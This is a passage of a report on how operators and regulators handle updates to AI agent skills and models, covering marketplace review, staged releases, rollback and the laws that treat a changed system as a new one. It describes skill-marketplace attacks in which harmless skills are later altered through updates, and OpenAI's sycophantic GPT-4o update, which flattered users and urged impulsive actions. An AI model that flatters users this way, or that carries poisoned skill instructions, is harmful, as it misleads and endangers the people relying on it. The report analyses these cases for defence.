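Open publishing lets unknown authors contribute and lets authors release fixes immediately. Under prior review, someone must approve a skill before anyone can install it. ClawHub lies between the two. Anyone may submit a skill, but according to OpenClaw, ClawHub initially hides each release and starts automated checks on it. For some skills stored on GitHub, users can force installation before the scan finishes. Vercel's skills.sh is more permissive. According to *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, the site hides flagged skills from its rankings and search results, but someone who opens a flagged skill's page directly sees a warning before installing it.

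Reviewing skills before publication would have helped most against the ones Koi found, which a competent reviewer could have rejected on submission. Reviewing only the first release would not have stopped AIR or the Paperclip attacker, since both submitted harmless material. To stop them, the marketplace would have to review every update and either forbid outside instructions that can change or keep checking them.

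Automated checks are cheap. Li cites a scanner that costs about $0.006 per skill, or roughly $520 for the 86,800 skills on skills.sh. Human review costs far more, especially if the scanners raise many false alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues report that ClawHub's scanners flagged up to 46.8% of its skills, which would be about 8,600 of the 18,412 listed in March. One reviewer spending ten minutes on each would need about 36 forty-hour weeks, not counting updates. Koi, which sells an automated alternative, believes manual review can't keep up once a marketplace has more than 2,000 skills.

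Reviewing every flagged skill would probably be mostly wasted work. Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 combinations of a flagged skill and the GitHub project it belonged to, and compared each skill with its project's documentation, code and history. Only 15 of the combinations, or 0.52%, still involved a suspicious project. Using several scanners does not easily settle which flags are correct, since The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that seven major scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of their combined flags.

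The low figure doesn't prove that the other 2,872 combinations were harmless. The method favors skills that fit their surroundings and projects with a long history and many users. The Paperclip attacker copied an entire genuine project, so the skills would have matched the code around them, although the project's age of a few days would have counted against it. AIR placed its skill in a collection that already had 36,000 stars. Project information can help a reviewer decide what to examine first, but an attacker can get some of the same favorable signals by copying or joining a genuine project.

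Review delays repairs, as pinning does. Huang and colleagues found that authors often revise a skill again within a week, so a slow marketplace could still be reviewing one release when the next arrives. The marketplace could review urgent repairs first, but attackers would then have a reason to describe their updates as urgent.

A marketplace that reviews everything in advance also decides who may publish and on what terms. ClawHub has considerable power even with open publishing. It requires authors to let anyone reuse their skills without credit, and it doesn't allow paid skills. It can ban a publisher automatically if its abuse checks give the same result after a warning expires, and it doesn't promise a warning for obvious abuse. There is an appeal process. Strict prior review would make ClawHub's mistakes worse for authors, because a wrongly rejected skill would never reach users who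 could speak up for it. If the marketplace also sold its own skills or security services, it would have a reason to favour them.

For skills that can do little damage, automated checks and open publishing are probably enough. Prior review is easier to justify for skills that handle money or passwords, and the operator is often better able to do it than the marketplace. The invoice company knows what access its agent needs and has to examine only the skills it uses. If it used 12 skills, each updated twice a month, and every review took an hour, reviews would take 24 hours a month. The company could approve each release by hash, copy the tax rules into the skill's folder and give its staff a way to delete a skill from all 4,000 deployments.

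## Testing and releasing an update in stages

The invoice company can read a new release of its invoice skill and approve it by hash. To learn how 4,000 agents will behave once they load it, though, the company has to run the release, first where it can do no harm and then on real invoices. In a staged release, an operator gives an update to a small part of the fleet and extends it to more of the fleet if nothing goes wrong. If something goes wrong, a rollback returns those deployments to the earlier version. Deployments that share a component can fail together, so releasing in stages also keeps a bad update from reaching every client on the same day.

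### The steps and what each can reveal

Suppose the company runs version 1.4 of the skill and the author publishes 1.5.

| Step | What the company does with 1.5 | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility check | Compares its files, permissions and tool calls with those of 1.4 | A renamed field, a request for new access | How the model will behave |
| Isolated test | Runs it on 1,000 stored invoices with a dummy bank | Frequent errors on familiar invoices | Rare errors, new kinds of invoice |
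| Running alongside | Gives both versions live invoices but lets only 1.4 act | Differences on current work | Errors that both versions make, and the effects of 1.5's own actions |
| Trial release | Lets it handle 1% of clients | The effects of real actions | Rare faults, clients unlike those in the trial |
| Monitoring | Tracks errors and complaints after full release | Slow or late problems | Anything nobody measures or reports |

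A version number can't replace the compatibility check. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, cite research finding that about a third of software library releases broke something that had worked before, despite their version labels. They divide compatibility into four questions: whether the rest of the system can still call the new version, whether the existing rules still cover what it does, whether it behaves as expected, and whether the system can still recover if it fails. People tend to forget the last one. In their example, a new grasping module for a robot grips 40% harder and skips an alignment check. It completes more grasps and stays within the force limit, but the rollback procedure relied on the alignment check.

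An isolated test is good evidence only if the developers haven't used the same cases to improve the update. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, recommends freezing the new version before testing it on fresh cases. If the developers correct it after seeing the results, they need another fresh set to test the corrected version. Lonkar also advises comparing important abilities with a fixed reference version, because small losses add up. If the company allowed each update to be half a percentage point less accurate than the one before, ten updates could lower accuracy by five points without any of them failing its comparison with the previous version.

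In "shadow mode", a new version runs alongside the existing one and logs what it would have done, while the existing version stays in control (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this approach for high-risk uses in clinical software, with staff at first recording the model's output but not acting on it.

The invoice company could safely run 1.5 alongside 1.4 on all 200,000 daily runs if it disabled every tool that 1.5 could use to change anything. Otherwise, suppliers might be paid twice. Its bill for the model would roughly double, and people would have to judge the runs where the versions disagreed. If they differed on 0.5% of runs, that would be 1,000 cases a day. Some comparisons would also end early. For example, if 1.5 tried to email a supplier for a missing order number, the supplier would never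 get the email or reply, so the company wouldn't learn what 1.5 would have done next.

### How much a trial release can show

Suppose a trial produces no wrong payments in n runs. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean trial is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that would still give a clean trial 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper bound on the error rate.

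A trial on 1% of the invoice fleet covers 40 deployments and makes 2,000 runs a day. To rule out a fault that misdirects 1 payment in 10,000, the company needs 30,000 clean runs, which takes 15 days. A one-day trial has only an 18% chance of showing the fault (1 − 0.9999^2,000). With 10% of the fleet, the 30,000 runs would take a day and a half. Running the update alongside the current version across the whole fleet would take less than four hours, provided someone could recognise the wrong payment among the cases where the two versions disagreed.

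A larger trial finds a rare fault sooner, but the fault does more harm before the company can stop the update. If stopping it takes two days after the first wrong payment, a fault of 1 in 10,000 causes an average of another 0.4 wrong payments in a 1% trial and another 40 in the whole fleet. A gross fault that misdirects ten payments per deployment on the first day would misdirect 400 in the trial and 40,000 across the fleet. A short, small trial therefore protects well against gross faults but provides only weak evidence about rare ones.

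The 3/n rule assumes that the runs in the trial resemble all the others. Suppose the fault affects only the 40 clients who pay in Swiss francs. A random trial of 40 clients has a 67% chance of including none of them, in which case running it longer with the same clients won't reveal the fault. The company should choose trial clients that cover every currency and type of business, or change them every few days. A trial that ends before the last day of the month will also miss faults in month-end payments.

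*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that the data may also shift while a company is comparing two versions. A wave of forged invoices could make 1.5 look worse than 1.4 did the month before, so the company should compare the two versions over the same days. It also has to check the trial payments itself, because a client may not notice a wrong one for weeks.

The calculation is harder if the old version also makes mistakes. Suppose 1.4 misdirects 1 payment in 10,000 and the company wants to know whether 1.5 is worse. In 30,000 runs, it would expect three errors at the old rate and six if the rate had doubled. If it stopped the trial at seven errors, it would reject an update with the old error rate about 3% of the time but catch a doubled rate only 39% of the time. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes the same difficulty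 in separating real declines from ordinary variation between runs.

Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If each day's figures have a 5% chance of looking bad by accident, 15 daily checks have a 54% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Lonkar recommends either fixed limits, such as stopping at a set number of errors, or statistical methods designed for repeated checks. The company should set the limits before the trial and name the person who can stop it.

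### What rollback cannot restore

Suppose version 1.5 has run for two days on 40 deployments. One agent saved a false bank account for a supplier in its memory and sent three payments there. Another told a supplier that it had rejected an invoice. The company returns all 40 deployments to version 1.4. Their files match the approved hashes again, but the first agent still has the false account in its memory and may send a fourth payment to it.

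*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, distinguishes between undoing a stored fact, a half-finished job and an outside effect, such as a payment. It found that researchers have built very few ways to undo outside effects. In the vast majority of the systems it covers, an operator who discovered a bad record could not list the decisions the agent had based on it.

Memory is the easiest of these to restore. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that saves snapshots of an agent's memory and can restore one by version or by a description in ordinary language. But if the company restored the snapshot from before the trial, it would also lose two days of correct notes. It could instead label every note with the version that wrote it and delete only those from 1.5, but any notes that 1.4 later based on the deleted ones would remain. A new version may also store notes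 in a format that the old one can't read, so Lonkar advises operators to rehearse a rollback, including any conversion of the memory.

A rollback can also happen while agents are in the middle of a job. If version 1.5 has sent a payment but not yet recorded it, version 1.4 may send it again. Because models sometimes repeat a request, the bank Nubank builds each tool so that a repeated request has no further effect (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*). The invoice company could number every payment and have the payment system ignore any number it has already processed.

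Once a payment has gone out, the company can only take a compensating action, such as asking the bank to recall the money. To do that, it has to know which payments version 1.5 made. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends that logs record each run's tool calls and the exact versions of the model, instructions and tools. Some actions have no remedy, and Lonkar advises operators to identify these before the trial and control them more strictly. A one-day hold on payments to new accounts would be one such control.

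Sometimes there is no usable earlier version to return to. The provider may have retired the old model, or the old skill may contain the security flaw that the update fixed.

### An experiment with a simulated robot

Qin and colleagues tested a staged update process on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. Each skill was a separate software module. They upgraded the modules over six rounds and repeated the experiment 15 times with different random conditions. For each module they prepared six sound new versions and eight with planted faults, such as a request for extra permissions or a weakened recovery procedure. One system never upgraded, a second installed every new version immediately, and a third used compatibility checks, isolated tests, a trial of the new version running alongside the old one, monitoring and rollback.

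| In the last round | No upgrades | Immediate upgrades | Staged upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Rule violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

An unsafe activation occurs when the system puts a new version into use and that version then leads to unsafe operation. The 60% is the share of activated versions that did so. The rule violation rate is the share of task attempts in which the robot broke, or nearly broke, one of its operating rules.

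The 60% reflects how many faults Qin and colleagues planted, not how often real upgrades are unsafe. They put faults in eight of every 14 versions, or 57%, so a system that accepted everything could be expected to end up near that figure. The standard deviation is 49 percentage points, which is what nine runs at 100% and six at 0% would produce, so the last upgrade was apparently unsafe in nine of the 15 runs. The useful result is that the staged system activated none of the unsafe versions.

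Staged upgrading was safer, but it may have improved performance less. It raised task completion by 1.9 points over no upgrading, compared with 7.4 points for immediate upgrading. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.094), and Qin and colleagues estimate that they would need 25 to 30 runs to settle it. In a further test under three sets of rules, they report that the staged process caught every faulty version but had a "false accept rate" of 54% to 64%. Both results can be right only if that rate counts sound versions that the process rejected, which would mean it rejected more than half of the good upgrades.

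Running the new version beside the old one on live input revealed regressions (ways in which the new version was worse) that isolated tests had missed. Isolated tests caught 60% of the regressions detected, and the other 40% appeared only in the side-by-side run. One kind, unstable repeated attempts at the same action, never appeared in isolated tests. The percentages cover only detected regressions, so they don't show how many both steps missed.

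To test rollback, Qin and colleagues upgraded the robot, then disturbed it with sensor noise, delays and shifted objects. They counted a rollback as successful if it returned the robot to safe operation. About 80% of rollbacks succeeded (79.8% in the abstract and 79.6% in the detailed results), across five runs with 48 attempts each. One failure in five is a high rate for a last safeguard, especially since the simulator can reset the robot instantly, while a real arm might be holding something.

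They also estimated what would happen without each step, this time over five runs.

| Version of the process | Unsafe activations | Successful rollbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0% | 79.6% |
| Without running alongside | 6.2% | 74.1% |
| Without isolated tests | 12.5% | 66.7% |
| Without monitoring | 10.4% | 52.1% |
| Without the check on recovery | 4.0% | 58.3% |
| Without rollback | 8.3% | 4.2% |
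| Interface and permission checks only | 16.7% | 41.7% |

Apart from immediate upgrading, checking the new version without running it led to the most unsafe activations. Qin and colleagues write that removing monitoring did the most damage overall, but in their results removing isolated tests led to more unsafe activations than removing monitoring did. Monitoring mattered more for rollback, presumably because a system that notices a fault late has more to recover from. Task completion stayed between 65.8% and 67.7% in all seven versions, so an operator who watched only that number would hardly notice a missing safeguard.

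These estimates are weaker evidence than the main results. Qin and colleagues calculated the results for the six reduced versions from recordings of the complete process. They report that new runs of two of these versions matched the estimates to within two points, but elsewhere they list new runs of the same two as future work.

The experiment's design also favours the process, because the people who built the process planted the faults and designed each one to fail one of the four compatibility questions. A fault that nobody had thought of would be a harder test. All the results come from one simulated arm, so the experiment didn't include a trial release to part of a fleet and can't show how large such a trial should be.

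### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A staged release can also fail because the company measures the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

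OpenAI tested the update in several stages before releasing it. The automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares them with the rest, the small trial group seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the good figures more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

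The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The rollback could not undo anything users had already done on the updated model's advice.

A larger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in its mistaken decision to release the update. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main reward that had limited sycophancy. The A/B test relied partly on the same ratings. If people tend to rate agreeable answers highly, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a trial that uses those ratings.

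Lonkar simulated this kind of error with invented data. Each of 3,000 campaigns included ten updates, about half of them harmful, and a scorer that could rate new versions too highly. When this overrating outweighed the harm, a rule that used the scores uncorrected accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 campaigns, even with 80,000 test cases per update. A rule that first measured the scorer's error against a trusted method and corrected for it accepted no harmful updates. But with only 5,000 cases, it also failed to accept between a quarter and half of the good updates. When Lonkar measured the scorer's error on unrepresentative cases, the corrected rule accepted a harmful update in every campaign.

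OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before release. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be minor, but it promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations.

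### What Anthropic and Nubank do

In April 2026, after the three changes that made Claude Code worse, Anthropic described how it would test and release updates. It had reversed the lower effort setting after 34 days, fixed the idle-session bug after 15 and withdrawn the word limits after four. For any change that might make the agent less capable, it now promises broader tests, a waiting period and a gradual release. It will test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions on each model separately and remove lines one at a time to see what each does. More of its staff will use the exact version that customers have.

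Nubank, which has more than 100 million users, runs agents that answer customers' questions on topics such as card deliveries and debts. Gupta and colleagues, who work there, explain that each instruction, procedure and tool description has its own version. A new agent version must first match or beat the current one in tests on real or simulated conversations. It then handles 1% to 5% of traffic while staff track satisfaction, errors and how often customers need a person.

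Nubank reruns every test before changing the model. When it moved the card agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, it found that GPT-4.1 had looked up customer data before answering without being told to, but GPT-5 did so only when the instructions required it. Adding one instruction solved this. Released versions of the card agent that had fewer failures in testing also tended to satisfy customers more. The tests are imperfect, though, because on four of them the language model that graded conversations agreed with human experts between 73% and 89% of the time.

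Gupta and colleagues also say that after changing one step of a procedure, a team does not need to retest the whole set of instructions. The failures at the other two companies are evidence against this. Anthropic found that its word limits, combined with other changes to the instructions, hurt programming quality, and OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o had each looked beneficial alone. The invoice company would do better to rerun its 1,000 test invoices even after a small edit.

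These are the companies' own descriptions, and neither company compares its practice with a simpler one. Ge and colleagues found the same gap in the 355 papers they reviewed, where controlled tests were common but evidence from sustained operation was limited.

### Separating urgent repairs from ordinary updates

A 15-day trial is hard to justify while attackers are exploiting the flaw that an update repairs. Suppose attackers are using forged invoices to hijack 40 of the company's 4,000 agents a day. They would hijack about 600 during the trial. If the untested repair had a 5% chance of stopping all 4,000 agents, releasing it immediately would stop 200 on average, and a stopped agent does less harm than a hijacked one.

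But the company could make a better choice than either by giving the repair to 1% of the fleet for an hour, then to 10% for another hour, and then to everyone. Attackers would compromise about three more deployments in those two hours. The first hour would provide about 83 runs, enough to rule out a failure rate above 3.6%, and the second about 830, enough to rule out one above 0.36%. Neither hour would reveal a fault that occurs in 1 in 10,000 runs, but the company would notice a repair that stops agents before it reached more than 400 of them.

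An outage in December 2025 shows what can happen when part of an urgent repair skips these stages. Cloudflare, which filters and delivers web traffic for other companies, was protecting its customers from a serious flaw in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. It was gradually releasing a change that let its firewall inspect larger requests. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, and engineers didn't need it at the time, so they switched it off through a separate system that reaches every server within seconds. That second change caused an outage of about 25 minutes. Cyber Daily's *Cloudflare’s own goal briefly disrupts more than a quarter of its web* (2025) reports that the outage affected more than a quarter of Cloudflare's web traffic.

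The change that caused the outage was not urgent but went out through the fast system, while the urgent change was being released in stages. The fast system had also spread a faulty change in an outage on 18 November. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant release is often useful but "rarely necessary", and began work on staged releases for configuration changes too. For ordinary software, it already requires each team to define in advance what counts as success, how the release will expand and what to do if it fails.

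An operator can separate the two kinds of update by what they change. The fast route would accept only changes that restrict the agent, such as blocking a web address, disabling a skill or holding payments to new accounts. A mistaken restriction usually causes a delay, which is easier to put right than a stolen payment. The repaired skill would go through all the ordinary stages while the restriction protects the clients. Cloudflare did something similar when it added a narrow rule to block the React attack. Its *WAF Release* (2025) lists the rule under the label "Emergency". Cloudflare revised the rule the next day, but changed only the description.

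The operator should decide which route an update takes by comparing the new files with the old ones rather than relying on the author's label. If an "urgent" release of the invoice skill also raised the payment limit or reworded the matching instructions, the company would send those parts through the ordinary route. Lonkar recommends sorting changes by risk before testing them, so that nobody can lower the standard after seeing the results. Some laws apply a related idea by letting a regulator approve certain kinds of change in advance.

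Restricting the agents can't contain every flaw. If a flaw affects how the model handles every invoice, the company must either stop the agents or install the repair within hours. For such a repair, it should name in advance who may authorise the two-hour release, keep the previous version ready, and run the skipped tests afterwards. It should also give the authorisation an expiry date, so that a hurried repair doesn't stay in use for months without further testing.

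## When the law treats an updated system as a new one

The invoice company decides for itself how thoroughly to test an update. A maker of cars or medical devices has less freedom, because a large enough change to those products legally requires a new assessment or approval. Legislators have defined "large enough" by the system's purpose, the risk the change creates, the computing power used to make the change and, in some laws, criteria the developer writes.

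### The EU AI Act's definition

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit. The provider of such a system must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, accuracy and human oversight.

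A substantial modification brings a new assessment. Under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, a change to a system already on the market or in service is substantial if:

- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and
- it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

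The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A provider could therefore change a system's intended purpose by advertising it for a new use, without modifying the software.

The new assessment is required even if the system stays with its current user, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, though, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body. The provider may not have to repeat the whole assessment, either. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, notes that the EU's general guide to product rules doesn't require new tests for aspects a modification doesn't affect.

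The Act's preamble sets a looser test than the definition. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a system counts as new after any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create duties of its own. A provider could therefore argue that it has to reassess only if the change does affect compliance, though it would have to test the changed system to find out.

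Article 43 also exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. CERRE observes that this gives providers a strategic choice, because the more changes they foresee in the first assessment, the fewer they have to reassess later. But an assessor would have almost nothing to assess in a plan that allowed "replacement of the model by any other model".

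### When someone else makes the change

A customer or another third party can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the provider's duties. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways this can happen: putting its own name on the system, making a substantial modification to it, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives an example of the third, in which an organisation that builds an agent to sift CVs can become a provider even if it did none of the original development.

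In a fleet, this can give deployments with identical files different legal statuses. If client 817 began using its invoice agent to rank job applicants, that client could become the provider of a high-risk system, while the other 3,999 clients would remain ordinary users. The invoice company would then no longer count as that system's provider, but it would still have to supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and ways the agent fails, and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system.

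The original provider might never hear of the change. CERRE finds no direct duty on the modifier to tell the provider, and a provider with many customers often can't see how they use its system.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its models, tools and other components, specifying the information and help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The author of a free marketplace skill would therefore probably have no obligations to the invoice company under this rule, even if the skill decided which payments went out.

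### The postponement and older systems

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

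Systems already in use on those dates remain exempt until they undergo "significant changes in their designs". The exemption applies to a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully put one unit into service before the date can keep supplying others under the exemption as long as the design stays the same. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

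The date of a fleet's first deployment therefore decides the status of all later deployments. Article 3 does not define "significant change", so it is unclear whether the term means the same as "substantial modification". The exemption also gives providers a reason not to redesign an old system, even when a redesign would make it safer.

### The compute threshold for modified models

The AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission presumes a significant change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

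If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, a company that modified it would reach the threshold at 10^25. If the invoice company fine-tuned the model on its own invoices with 10^21 operations, it would use one ten-thousandth of the threshold. Outsiders often don't know how much computing power a developer used. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the threshold is then a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

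Sources differ on how strictly the numerical threshold applies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats meeting it as the condition for becoming a provider, and says most fine-tuning will fall below it. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes a case-by-case assessment in which the threshold only creates a presumption. Under that assessment, a small modification that removed a model's safeguards might still count as significant.

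The threshold applies only to downstream companies. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), any later training by the original provider never creates a new model. If OpenAI retrained a hosted model without renaming it, the guidelines would treat it as the same model, even if the invoice agent then behaved very differently.

### Medical devices: approving the plan for a change

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared must normally make a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Software based on machine learning may improve every few months, and a full submission each time would be slow. In December 2022 Congress therefore allowed manufacturers to agree on changes with the FDA in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA issued final guidance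 on such plans for AI software in December 2024 and a revised version in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make. It also explains whether the device will make them automatically and whether they will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals.
- The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and deliver the update, with limits that each new version has to meet.
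- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, the effect of one change on another, and the cumulative effect of them all.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. Any other significant change goes through the ordinary procedure.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before Congress passed the rule. In its 2021 action plan for AI software, the agency noted that the manufacturer had used a predetermined change control plan for future modifications.

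The AI Act's exemption for changes fixed in advance resembles this procedure, but FDA staff examine the plan and can reject a vague one. For most of the AI Act's listed uses, the provider assesses its own plan, and an authority would probably see it only in a later investigation.

### Vehicles: an identifier for the approval

A car maker in Europe needs approval for each type of vehicle before selling it, but updates can change the vehicle's software for years afterwards. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, covers these updates in the countries that apply it, which include the members of the EU but not the United States.

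The regulation first requires the manufacturer to have a software update management system, which is a set of documented procedures. The manufacturer must be able to identify every version of the relevant software, find the vehicles an update is meant for, and check that the update is compatible with their configuration. Before releasing an update, it must determine and record whether the update affects any approved system, or adds or alters functions that were not there at approval. The approval authority certifies these procedures for up to three years.

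The second element is the RXSWIN, short for "RX software identification number". The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so R79SWIN identifies the software that matters for approval under Regulation 79, which covers steering. If a change to that software requires a new approval or an extension of the old one, the manufacturer must also change the identifier. Inspectors can read it through the vehicle's standard diagnostic port.

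Unlike a content hash, an RXSWIN can stay the same through many updates that don't affect the approval. The manufacturer's records link it to the exact software versions and to data for checking that nobody has altered them. An inspector can therefore verify that a car still matches its approval without examining every file. The invoice company could do the same by giving each approved combination of components an approval number and listing the manifests it covers. Someone would still have to judge whether an existing approval covers each new manifest.

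### Frontier models: criteria the developer writes

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which the law defines as general models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

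SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they determine when a modification is substantial enough for a new report. Legislators amended New York's RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it close to the Californian law. The act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same trigger and also leaves the phrase undefined.

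Outsiders can at least compare a developer's conduct with the criteria it has published. But a developer could set those criteria so high that only a model with a new name would meet them. Neither law would have required a report for the three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026, since none of them altered the model.

### Liability after an update

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, wherever the software runs. It determines who pays if an updated product injures someone, but does not require approval before an update.

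Under the old rules, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect did not exist when the product went on sale. Under the new directive, it can't use that defence if the defect came from an update within its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The preamble makes an exception for an owner who fails to install a safety update the manufacturer has supplied. An operator that pins a component and ignores fixes could therefore weaken its legal position.

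The directive has its own test for substantial modification. If product safety law sets a threshold, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or raises the risk. Someone who makes such a change outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies the product or puts it into use, becomes liable as a manufacturer. The ten-year limit on claims also restarts for the modified product. Under the preamble, substantial modifications can include changes from an AI system's continued learning.

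The directive would not help the client whose payment went to the wrong account. Only natural persons can claim under it, for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. A business that loses money has to rely on its contract with the invoice company or on other national law.

### Four changes to the invoice agent

The invoice agent is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, under which a system can count as a listed high-risk use only if its intended purpose matches one on the list. The listed areas include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Paying a company's suppliers is not among them, and having a person check the payments would not change the classification.

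None of the four changes below would therefore be a substantial modification of the agent as it stands. The company could let the agent spend ten times as much without a person's approval, and the AI Act would require no new assessment. The Act's list covers dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a business can lose a lot of money without endangering any of them.

To see how the test would work, suppose the company sells a version that also decides which private customers may pay in instalments. Rating individuals' creditworthiness is a listed use. Suppose also that the duties already apply and that the company has assessed this version.

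In the first change, the skill's author corrects the wording of an instruction that let agents accept a new bank account whenever the supplier's name matched. This restores the behaviour the company had documented, so it looks like maintenance, which the EU's general guide to product rules treats as harmless if compliance is unaffected. But Anthropic's word limits showed that an edit's length is a poor guide to its effect, so the company would have to rerun its tests before it could call the repair routine.

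The second change is a new skill that lets the agent refund customers without asking a person. CERRE suggests that guidelines should address added tools, changes to human oversight, and new functions that create new risks. The refund skill involves all three, so it would probably be a substantial modification unless the company had covered refunds in its first assessment.

The third is a replaced model. CERRE discusses a similar case where the vendor of a recruitment system swaps the underlying model for a newer one and the system's accuracy changes considerably. Whether that change is substantial depends on whether the vendor anticipated such updates in its assessment. The invoice company could have planned for a successor model that passes the same tests within stated limits. It is harder if the model's provider replaces the model without telling the company, because the company then doesn't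 know to reassess the system. Its written agreement with the provider should therefore require notice.

The fourth is learning from use. The agent notes which customers pay late and uses these notes when it next decides on instalments. This would be exempt if the company had fixed in advance what the agent may record and how far the notes may influence a decision. CERRE adds that changes beyond those limits could create new risks and so fall outside the exemption. The Act refers to systems that "continue to learn" but does not settle whether written notes count as learning when the model stays the same.

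The next table compares the results with those for similar changes to products that the other rules cover.

| Change | AI Act, for the credit version | FDA rules, in a medical device | UN Regulation 156, in a car | SB 53 and RAISE, for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording repair | Probably not substantial, if tests confirm it | No submission unless it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The maker checks and records its effect on approved systems | No report, unless the developer's criteria include it |
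| New power to act | Probably substantial, unless planned | Probably a new submission | The maker must identify the added function; new approval or extension if it affects the approved type | No report for a skill outside the model |
| Replaced model | Depends on the plan and the effect | New submission if significant, unless the plan covers it | New approval or extension if it affects the approved type | The new model's developer publishes a report |
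| Learning from use | Exempt within limits fixed in advance | Only as the plan allows, if significant | May escape, because no update package arrives | No report for notes outside the model |

Regulation 156 would detect changes most reliably, because the manufacturer has to examine every update, including those that turn out not to matter. The FDA's procedure is the strictest about learning. Under the frontier laws, the public would find out about a replaced model, but the invoice company would have no duty because it only switched to it. For a product that could injure people, such as a household robot, the liability directive could apply to all four changes, but only after someone had been hurt.

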